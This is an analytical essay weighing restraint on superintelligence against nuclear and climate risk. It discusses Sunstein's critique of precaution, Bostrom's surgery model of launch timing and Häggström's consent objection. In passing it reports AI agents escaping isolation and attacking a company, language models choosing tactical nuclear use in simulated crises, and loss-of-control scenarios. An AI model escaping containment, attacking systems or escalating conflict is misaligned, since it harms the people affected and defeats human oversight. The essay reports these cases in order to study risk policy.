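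With this method, readers can see which estimates they disagree with, but small disagreements compound. Raising each of the four numbers by ten percentage points gives about 25%, and lowering each by ten gives about 6%. Incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face can improve the estimates for only some of the steps. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, although he finds a 10% chance of human extinction by AI within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

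Further research could move the 10% estimate for AI a long way in either direction, while the 0.1% estimate for climate change is already based on decades of measurement. The AI estimate should still be taken into account, but its uncertainty is a reason to prefer precautions that also produce evidence.

### How the hazards differ

Carbon dioxide is hard to remove from the atmosphere, although temperatures should roughly stop rising once net emissions reach zero. Nuclear arsenals are easier to reverse, and governments have dismantled tens of thousands of warheads, but nobody can undo a nuclear war. AI is also reversible while developers control their systems, because they can delete a dangerous model or stop running it, but they mostly lose that option once a system has escaped or its weights are public. The knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons or AI is permanent.

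The three risks unfold at different speeds. A nuclear missile can travel from Russia to the United States in about half an hour, which leaves a president only minutes to decide how to respond. Climate change takes decades, so governments have time to correct a weak policy, though each delay makes the eventual warming worse. AI capabilities improve over months, and nobody knows how quickly a loss of control would unfold. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has said that the world may not have the decades to respond to AI that it had for climate change.

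Nine states control all the nuclear weapons, and in each of them a few people can order their use. Greenhouse gases come from billions of people and almost every industry. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, control the most advanced AI, so it is much easier to restrict at the source than carbon. Governments have begun to restrict it. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. If cheaper methods let many more groups build such systems, the number of people who must agree to restraint would grow quickly.

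A technology's benefits also affect how much people give up by restraining it. Supporters of nuclear weapons credit them with deterring war, but consumers don't use them, and a country can prosper without any. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so early cuts were expensive, but they became much easier as solar panels and batteries got cheaper. AI offers medical research and cheaper services as well as military advantage. If nobody built stronger models, people could still get some of these benefits from today's models.

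### Precaution in the Manhattan Project

In the summer of 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group in Berkeley, California, to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to travel across the country to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Another member of the group, Hans Bethe, soon concluded that it couldn't happen.

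Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first test. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if it produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. They assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than it probably does, and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. At the closest point, losses were about 1.6 times gains, at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce. They nevertheless recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

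The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that anyone had worked with such a probability and said the event was impossible. Either way, scientists investigated a mechanism that looked plausible in 1942, and their findings removed the reason for concern. That is how the European Commission's procedure is supposed to work, except that the scientists judged the risk of their own wartime project in secret and the rest of humanity had no say.

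Physicists can also get such calculations wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the fuel's ingredients, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The atmospheric calculation had a better safeguard because it used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but these only cover errors that somebody has thought of.

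In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they would lose control of a superintelligence. Asking companies to take this responsibility is reasonable, but their calculation would only weakly resemble the one from 1942, when the physicists already knew the laws that governed heat and radiation. Nobody knows comparable laws for the goals of a system more capable than its designers, so a company's Compton constant would depend heavily on assumptions like Carlsmith's.

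### Precaution in the climate convention

Governments wrote precaution into the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Under Article 3.3, countries should take precautionary measures to anticipate, prevent or minimise the causes of climate change. The article repeats the Rio Declaration's rule about scientific uncertainty almost word for word, and adds that the measures should secure global benefits at the lowest possible cost.

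Under Article 3.3, as under other weak versions of the principle, governments could cite cost as a reason to do little. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1992.

Article 3.3 let governments start negotiating before scientists had firmly attributed warming to human activity, and those talks produced the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Ord thinks climate action has kept emissions lower than they would otherwise have been. But the precautionary principle did not set the size of the cuts. An AI treaty that copied Article 3.3 would probably have the same weakness, and would need a separate instrument with specific limits.

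### What the treaties show about restraint

Arms control is the more encouraging precedent, because governments that deeply distrusted each other still managed to limit weapons that each regarded as vital. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and pressure from both superpowers. Global stockpiles have also fallen, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today.

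The gains from arms control can be lost, though. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Ord had already called growing stockpiles the most likely outcome, and the tournament's superforecasters expected about 13,500 warheads by 2040. An AI agreement would face the same danger if relations between its main parties collapsed.

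Climate treaties have had nearly universal membership but weak obligations. Kyoto bound only industrialised countries; the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. For AI, including the few countries that can build the most advanced systems would matter more than broad membership, so the nuclear model of a small group of essential parties fits better.

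Restraint on AI would be harder to verify than restraint on nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and under New START inspectors could visit bases and count warheads. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no such inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, which makes it more like a germ culture than a missile. Training the most advanced models is easier to detect because it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could therefore count chips much as they count centrifuges, until better methods let developers train dangerous systems on far fewer chips.

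AI's commercial value also makes restraint difficult, and in this respect AI is closer to fossil fuels than to nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty separates weapons from civil nuclear power, and inspectors check that countries don't divert uranium from power to weapons. The same AI model may help a chemist design medicines and a criminal break into a bank. Limiting what it can do means giving up some profitable uses too, and investors have already paid for the data centres. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War arms treaties.

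Both sets of treaties also cover things that already existed. Governments limited nuclear weapons after Hiroshima had shown their effects, and they limited emissions from industries they could measure. A ban on superintelligence would have to come before anyone had built it. States have occasionally banned weapons before using them. They prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 and blinding laser weapons in 1995, but few military leaders strongly wanted either.

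The nearest precedent for controlling a prized technology early is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put all dangerous atomic activity under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. An AI agreement that froze the current leader's advantage would invite the same objection from everyone behind it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the AI race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments, and the Baruch Plan failed when just one essential government refused to join.

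The best time to agree on restraint may be before anyone builds a superintelligence. A state that gives up its nuclear weapons has to trust rivals not to keep theirs, whereas nobody yet has a superintelligence to hide. However, the evidence of danger is also weakest before one is built.

### AI and the risk of nuclear war

Treating AI, nuclear weapons and climate change as separate risks can mislead, because a nuclear war started by an AI error would be both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its expert panel disagreed about how separate these risks are. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Experts who gave AI a higher share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered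 the main non-AI dangers substantial on their own.

The clearest link between AI and nuclear risk is in warning systems. Software that combines satellite and radar data could spot false alarms faster than people do, giving leaders more time. It could also make errors that its operators can't explain, and officers who have learned to trust it may not dismiss a false warning as Petrov did. AI could also make war more likely if it helped one side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles, because a government that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack would have a reason to launch early.

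In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published a study of simulated nuclear crises in which three leading language models played 21 games against one another. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. This is a good argument against letting such models advise on nuclear strategy without close supervision. It is weaker evidence about real crises, because the models faced no real consequences, the design of the game affects how players escalate, and no government has proposed letting a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

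In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly went further in late 2025 with a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Biden and Xi's statement also covers only the final decision. A president who decides in ten minutes on the basis of an AI's warning keeps formal control but may have very little real choice.

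Rivalry over AI might cause a conflict even if AI were kept out of nuclear weapons systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state which saw a rival nearing AI dominance would try to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They hoped this threat would deter everyone from a reckless attempt, as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear strike. The comparison is doubtful, because a dangerous advance in software is harder to recognise than a missile launch. A government could strike too early or bomb an ordinary data centre by mistake.

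In a September 2026 poll for Politico, reported in IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), nearly half of Trump voters said that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. No country has yet gone to war over AI, but the possibility is plausible enough to deserve attention from diplomats. The evidence for it is thinner than the evidence about warning systems, which have already produced false alarms.

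### AI and the climate

AI's effect on the climate is much easier to measure. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% in 2030. It put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and projected that they would rise to 300 million tonnes by 2035 in its main scenario and 500 million in its highest. AI accounts for only part of these totals, since data centres also store photographs and run ordinary websites.

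AI's electricity burden is heavier in the United States. According to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI's share of American electricity to rise from 1% to 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) caution in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel's forecasts in general involve much uncertainty and disagreement. The climate effect will depend on whether utilities meet the demand with gas and coal or with cleaner sources. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for only five risks even with practical safeguards, and environmental harm was one of them.

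AI can also reduce emissions, for instance by balancing electricity grids or cutting the energy that factories and buildings waste. The International Energy Agency estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, around 5% of energy-related emissions. In 2025, Nicholas Stern, an economist known for his work on climate change, and his co-authors calculated a larger cut of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from power, food and road transport alone.

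By the agency's figures, the possible savings are more than four times the data centres' emissions in its main scenario, but the agency warned that nothing currently ensures that companies will adopt the applications widely enough to achieve them. A fifth of the savings would be 280 million tonnes, slightly less than the data centres emit. Cheaper energy services might also lead people to use more of them, and oil companies use AI to find and extract more oil.

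The agency counted only applications that already exist, so those savings would still be possible under a limit on building more capable AI. The limit could delay new discoveries, such as a better battery material, but the agency did not include these in its estimate.

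## The objection that restraint is also dangerous

Germany closed its nuclear reactors to prevent accidents, and people died from coal smoke instead. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that trade-offs like this are so common that a strong precautionary principle leads "in no direction at all". If his argument works against every version of the principle, premise 3 of the case for restraint on AI is false.

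### The paralysis argument

Sunstein's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A strong precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm until somebody has shown the step to be safe.
- In the cases people argue about, every option might cause serious harm, including strict regulation and doing nothing.
- The principle therefore forbids every option.

For example, a regulator that requires many years of trials for new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. Approving drugs faster would save some of those patients but expose others to dangerous drugs. If the precautionary principle covers both kinds of death, no approval policy satisfies it. The same is true of AI, because building it might lead to a loss of control, and holding it back might leave people to die of diseases it could have cured.

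The reasoning is valid, so a defender of precaution has to reject a premise. Sunstein accepts that his description of the rule fits only the strictest wordings. The Rio Declaration, for example, forbids nothing, so his argument doesn't apply to it. His claim that every option might cause serious harm is more open to dispute. Every option carries some chance of harm, but the rule forbids them all only if each carries a harm that meets the same damage condition on equally good evidence, and nobody can know in advance that this is true in all cases.

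Sunstein also explains why so many people think the principle does give guidance. They feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and overlook the benefits they would forgo without it. They tend to see nature as benign and danger as man-made. They judge a risk by how easily they can recall examples, which is why air travel worries the public more than heat waves do. They think about how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. They look at one problem at a time, so they miss a regulation's effects elsewhere. Sunstein adds that some people use the principle for their own ends, such as European farmers who appeal to precaution to keep out American competitors.

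Some of this fits the AI debate well. Films make a machine takeover easy to picture, while news reports about AI policy don't mention the patient who dies in 2034 because restraint delayed a drug until 2036. But the same psychology can also make people too calm about AI. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, and Sunstein himself has written that people often neglect dangers they have never experienced. Explaining why people fear something also doesn't show that they are wrong to fear it.

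Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, recommends looking at all the risks at once and weighing costs against benefits. This works reasonably well for arsenic in drinking water, where scientists have data on doses and deaths, but much less well for AI, where one group of informed forecasters put the risk at 0.12% and another at 20%. An analyst could justify almost any policy by choosing a number within that range.

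### Trading one risk for another

The risk analyst John Graham and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener had already worked out how to study such cases in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). In their terms, the "target risk" is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a "countervailing risk" is any danger the measure creates. They then ask whether the two risks involve the same kind of harm and whether they fall on the same people. The examples in this table apply their scheme to AI.

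| | The same people bear the new risk | Other people bear it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Risk offset:* a careful company stops, and a careless one builds the same uncontrollable system | *Risk transfer:* a country bans tests of hacking agents, and companies run them abroad, where they endanger foreign firms |
| **Different kind of harm** | *Risk substitution:* people avoid a loss of control but wait longer for a cure | *Risk transformation:* a country limits AI to protect its own voters from propaganda, and patients elsewhere wait longer for cheap diagnoses |

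Graham and Wiener want regulators to compare the size of the two risks and look for measures that reduce both. Governments adopted such a measure for refrigeration when they agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. For AI, a similar measure might restrict the most dangerous general systems but not narrow medical ones.

This approach removes much of the paralysis, because two risks are seldom equally large. It also raises a question of fairness that is easy to miss when comparing totals. A measure that prevents more deaths than it causes may still be unjust if the people who die from it never faced the original danger.

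Graham later oversaw federal regulation at the White House. In a 2002 speech that Sunstein quotes, he said the US government supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal precautionary principle "mythical", like a unicorn.

### The innovation principle

Opponents of AI regulation mention lost benefits more than any other countervailing risk. *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warns that precaution would reduce economic growth, competitiveness and social progress. Castro and McLaughlin propose an "innovation principle" instead. It holds that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk, so governments should encourage innovation and solve specific problems if they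 occur.

After the release of ChatGPT, ITIF restated its case in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023), which argues that many proposed laws would harm innovation because few policymakers had considered what responsible regulation involves. By 2026, President Trump supported the general view.

The innovation principle is sensible for most uses of AI. If a program that sorts job applications turns out to be biased, the company can correct it and compensate the people it rejected. Waiting for evidence of a problem then does less harm than forbidding every program that might have one.

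The innovation principle is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose 999 innovations in 1,000 are worth +10 each and the remaining one is worth −100,000. The average innovation is then worth about −90. A rule based on how often technologies go wrong leaves out how badly they can go wrong, and nobody can solve the problem of extinction after it has occurred. A defender of the principle could make an exception for such cases, but AI's critics are asking for that same exception.

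### Superintelligence as surgery

Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to establish extinction by AI as a serious subject, has also quantified the harm that restraint could do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to a heart patient having a risky operation, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table but can expect many healthy years if they survive, whereas without surgery a small daily risk of death will add up and kill them fairly soon.

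In this comparison, humanity's fatal condition is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He also expects it to reduce other threats to civilisation, but his basic calculation doesn't depend on that.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. If medicine could keep everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

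(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029. On these assumptions, the launch raises the life expectancy of people alive today as long as x, the chance that it kills them all, is below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk depends on how much people would gain from superintelligence. If it added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, that risk would be 67%.

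Few people would take such a gamble. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He later uses a standard formula from health economics in which each extra year counts for less than the one before. With his middle setting, the limit in the simple comparison falls from 97% to about 93%. Even fairly strong caution of this kind lowers the limit only slightly, because the prize is 35 times the stake.

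### Waiting for a safer operation

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk every year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which research reduces that risk. The delay that gives people alive today the most expected years is

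t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. The expression equals 2.68, its natural logarithm is 0.99, and dividing that by r gives a delay of 9.4 years.

The paper also considers people who care less about years in the distant future. The table gives the best delay in years, calculated from the paper's formulas, first with no such discount and then with a discount of 3% a year.

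| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 / 0 | 0.7 / 2.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 / 29 | 9.4 / 11.3 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| 80% | 14 / 76 | 13.8 / 15.8 | 4.6 / 4.6 |

Long waits are unnecessary if safety research progresses fast, and often pointless if it progresses very slowly and future years of life aren't discounted. Discounting lengthens the wait because centuries of extra life lose much of their value, while dying soon remains almost as bad. The effect is large when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, a modest discount changes the advice from launching today to waiting 29 years.

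The best delay is shorter if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. With the 3% discount, a risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, doubling the quality of later life shortens the best delay from 11.3 years to 6.7. Even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch under these assumptions, because people would still want to survive the launch to enjoy that future.

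Under the model, it is best to launch at risks that most people would find shocking. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year and there is no discounting, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would then do more harm than good, because the risk would fall by about two percentage points while 2.5% of people would die of other causes, most of whom would have benefited from the launch.

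The 2.5% figure is too high for short delays. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, while 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population. Bostrom's model uses the same death rate for everyone at all times, but most people alive today are decades away from dying. At the actual rate, waiting another year would still be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6%. The correction matters less for long delays, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

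Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before anyone can build such a system from the time after. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a working system, since they can then study it and use it to help with the research. In this model, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years at that stage. In some scenarios, it is also best to hurry to reach it.

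He then adds safety tests. The developer starts without knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs a new test each time research has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. If someone is willing to act on the results, the tests still help, because the developer can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures.

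The best date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch, whereas a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that the best date moves earlier if governments give extra weight to the worst-off, as many philosophers think they should, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have less time to wait and more to gain.

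Bostrom limits his conclusions to people who exist now and leaves future generations for later work. In discussion of the paper, he added that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Future generations

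Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, which greatly affects the result. In the model, a world where everyone alive dies of old age and leaves children behind is no better than one where everyone lives just as long and humanity then ends, though most people would see an immense difference between the two.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) people could still live on Earth. If those people count as much as people alive today, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 10¹⁴ expected lives, as many as die worldwide in about 1.6 million years at the present rate. On this view, even a small gain in safety more than justifies a delay of decades. Bostrom reached much the same conclusion in 2003.

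Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, doesn't base his case on estimates of how many people could live in the future. He points out that the larger estimates, taken literally, would imply that crossing a street is too dangerous, because any action has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends humanity. He now considers arguments about the far future an impractical detour when AI might kill people alive today by 2030.

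A smaller concession is enough to change Bostrom's result. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, then in the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%. People can care that much about what happens after their death without accepting any theory about trillions of unborn people.

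Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Bostrom considers love for relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents'. That argument covers only concern for people now alive, and many people also want humanity to continue. Häggström thinks the average person would be appalled to hear that a chance of living to 1,000 could justify even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030.

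Defenders of the paper can reply that people show limited concern for the distant future in practice. Governments, for example, spend far more on their current citizens than on anyone who might live in the year 2500. But Bostrom's model has to assume that people don't care whether there are any later generations, which is much more extreme than caring less about them.

Häggström is angriest about what he calls the paper's "deniability clause", the statement that it only explores one perspective. He fears that politicians will remember the comparison with surgery but forget that it depends on that perspective. Bostrom discloses the assumption by putting the words "existing people" in his title. However, his conclusion says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and a busy minister could easily take that as his verdict.

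### Consent

A heart patient decides whether to have their own operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, many of them healthy, and most would have had no say. Häggström notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent in his paper.

Häggström makes the point with a story about a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks his passengers, a family of three, whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström was writing. He admits that a useful AI model is worth far more than five minutes and that nobody knows the probability of disaster. But the risk Altman was taking fell on all of humanity,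 and unlike the driver, he hadn't asked the people it affected.

Doctors must obtain informed consent from each patient, but that rule doesn't transfer easily to projects that affect everybody. If each person on Earth could veto superintelligence, one refusal would stop it, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects in history. If the project may go ahead despite some refusals, the people who refused haven't consented. Häggström acknowledges this problem and asks for collective consent instead. In his 2025 paper, that means democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand the subject. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

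No institution can hold such a vote, and an American election can't give consent on behalf of Kenyans. A defender of rapid AI development can reply that a dying patient never agreed to a ban on the technology that might have saved them. The two cases still seem different, because someone who is ill has a strong claim to a treatment, but not usually to one that might kill their neighbours. That objection no longer applies if the neighbours agree to take the risk.

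The consent objection therefore shows that the people who bear the risk should have a say in how much of it to accept, whatever the models imply. It doesn't show that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction, which he calls his "Faust parameter". Even if that number is right for him, he can't set it for everyone else. Häggström declines to name his own number, but places it well below the current risk, which he thinks is at least 10%.

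### Doubts about the longer life

In Bostrom's model, mortality falls as soon as the launch succeeds. That is optimistic, because new treatments need trials, factories and clinics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in areas where safety is critical, and medicine is one of them. Bostrom expects clinical trials to delay any medical gains from systems just short of superintelligence.

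Doubt about the benefits weakens his simplest result less than one might expect. Suppose a successful launch had a 10% chance of bringing lives of 1,400 years, and otherwise people would live as long as they do now. Life expectancy after a success would average 176 years, and the acceptable risk would still be 77%. With a 1% chance of the longer lives, the acceptable risk would be 25%. To lower it to 1% through doubt alone, a sceptic would have to think the longer lives almost impossible.

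Who would receive the treatment matters much more. Suppose that a tenth of humanity lived for 1,400 years and everyone else lived 40. The average is again 176 years, so the calculation still justifies a 77% risk of killing everyone. But nine people in ten would gain nothing, and any risk would shorten their life expectancy. The average doesn't show whether everybody benefits or only a few do, and the history of expensive medicines gives little reason to assume that access would be equal.

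The surgery comparison also assumes that there is no other treatment. Researchers already study ageing without superintelligence, and narrower AI systems might help them. Bostrom agrees that if people became confident that 90% of age-related decline would disappear within five years, it might make sense to spend 50 years on safety research before launching superintelligence. The wait would then add less risk of death than people now face in ten years. But he treats this scenario as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

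His calculation also gives failure a value of zero, as if death were the worst possible outcome. If AI could leave people alive under a permanent tyranny, some failures would be worse than death, and the acceptable risk would be lower.

### Whether the rule forbids restraint

The most direct answer to Sunstein is Steel's consistency test, which rules out a precaution only if the rule that recommends it would also forbid it. Restraint on AI, even if it has large drawbacks, fails this test only if it threatens a harm that meets the same damage condition, on evidence that meets the same knowledge condition.

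If the damage condition is human extinction, the cures lost to restraint don't meet it, because people have always died of disease and humanity has survived. Restraint could still fail the test if it made extinction more likely in some other way.

If the damage condition is the death of hundreds of millions of people, restraint is harder to defend. At the present rate, more than 600 million people will die over the next ten years. Sunstein would see loss aversion in the argument that disease will kill them and restraint won't. A government that blocked a proven cure for cancer could hardly claim to have done no harm.

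Chemists already use AI to design medicines, but nobody has reversed ageing in a person. AI agents, by contrast, have already escaped their isolation and attacked a company. So under a knowledge condition that requires a plausible mechanism and some observed steps, the fear of losing control has somewhat better support than the hope of 1,400-year lives. But anyone who believes that AI will soon be clever enough to overpower humanity should probably also believe that it could speed up medicine a great deal, so a defender of restraint can't dismiss the cures as fantasy.

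The length of the restraint matters too. A two-year pause denies the cures only to people who die during those two years, while a permanent ban denies them to everyone. A short pause that makes a launch much safer can pass Steel's test even if lost cures count as harm, and in many of Bostrom's own scenarios it raises the life expectancy of people alive today. A defender of a permanent ban would have to make extinction the damage condition or show that people could get most of the same cures without superintelligence.

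## Whether existing risks are a reason to hurry

A pause on AI would leave nuclear arsenals and greenhouse gas emissions as they are. If a safe superintelligence could end both dangers, each year of restraint would expose people to them for another year. Premise 4 of the case for restraint fails if that exposure outweighs the safety people gain by waiting.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk because every additional year brings another chance of war. A step risk comes once, from passing into a new condition, and creating superintelligence is the usual example. Delaying superintelligence gives people more time to reduce the step risk, but the state risks meanwhile keep accumulating.

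A popular version of the argument for speed gives the transition risk very little weight. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, lists nuclear weapons, pandemics, bioengineering and the climate as dangers that already exist. It concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes the failure of civilisation more likely. The article is right that a yearly risk that never falls will almost certainly lead to catastrophe eventually, but that may take a long time. At 0.1% a year the average wait is 1,000 years, and a ten-year pause adds about one percentage point of risk. Whether the pause is worth the added risk depends on how much safer AI becomes in that time.

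### How long to wait

Damon Binder published a simple model of this choice in 2021. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic study of how to pace AI, uses the same basic condition. Binder's model counts only extinction, so the only reason to hurry is that something else might destroy humanity first. Bostrom's comparison with surgery relied instead on ordinary deaths from age and disease.

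Let h be the background hazard, the yearly probability of catastrophe from sources other than AI. If it stays constant, humanity's chance of surviving t years without superintelligence is e^(−ht). Let r be the transition risk, the chance that a superintelligence launched now would kill everyone, and let safety research reduce r at a yearly rate d. A launch that goes well ends the background hazard for good. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, so its chance of success is

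e^(−ht) × (1 − r).

Waiting a little longer improves this chance as long as

d × r > h × (1 − r).

The left side is the transition risk that research removes in a year. The right side is the chance that humanity dies during that year when a launch would have gone well. The two sides are equal when

r = h / (h + d).

Humanity should wait until the transition risk falls to this threshold, then launch. The starting risk affects how long that takes, but not the threshold.

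In the table, the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by a little under 10% a year (d = 0.1). The first row combines Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change, which are each 0.1% per century. The last row could represent a government that fears a nuclear attack and thinks only of its own country's survival.

| Background hazard per year | Launch when transition risk reaches | Wait | Chance of success |
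|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 0.02% | 78 years | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years | 77% |

Launching immediately would give a 50% chance of success in every row. It would be the best choice only if the background hazard were at least 10% a year, 5,000 times the figure from Ord's estimates. If those estimates are anywhere near right, nuclear war and climate change justify very little haste.

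But the model doesn't support a permanent ban. If the background hazard stays constant, extinction is certain in the long run, so a launch is eventually worthwhile however dangerous it remains. By contrast, *The Economics of p(doom)*, which weighs economic growth against extinction, finds that if nobody can reduce the extinction risk from AI to zero, a planner acting for all of humanity may prefer never to build AI that can do all human work. That result assumes that people gain less and less from extra wealth and that the total benefit has a limit. Without that limit, a rich enough future could justify the risk.

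The last row of the table shows a conflict between one country's interest and humanity's. If the background hazard for humanity is 0.1% a year, a government that chooses the best date for itself, based on a hazard of 1%, launches 22 years too early for humanity. Humanity's chance of success then falls from 95% to 89%.

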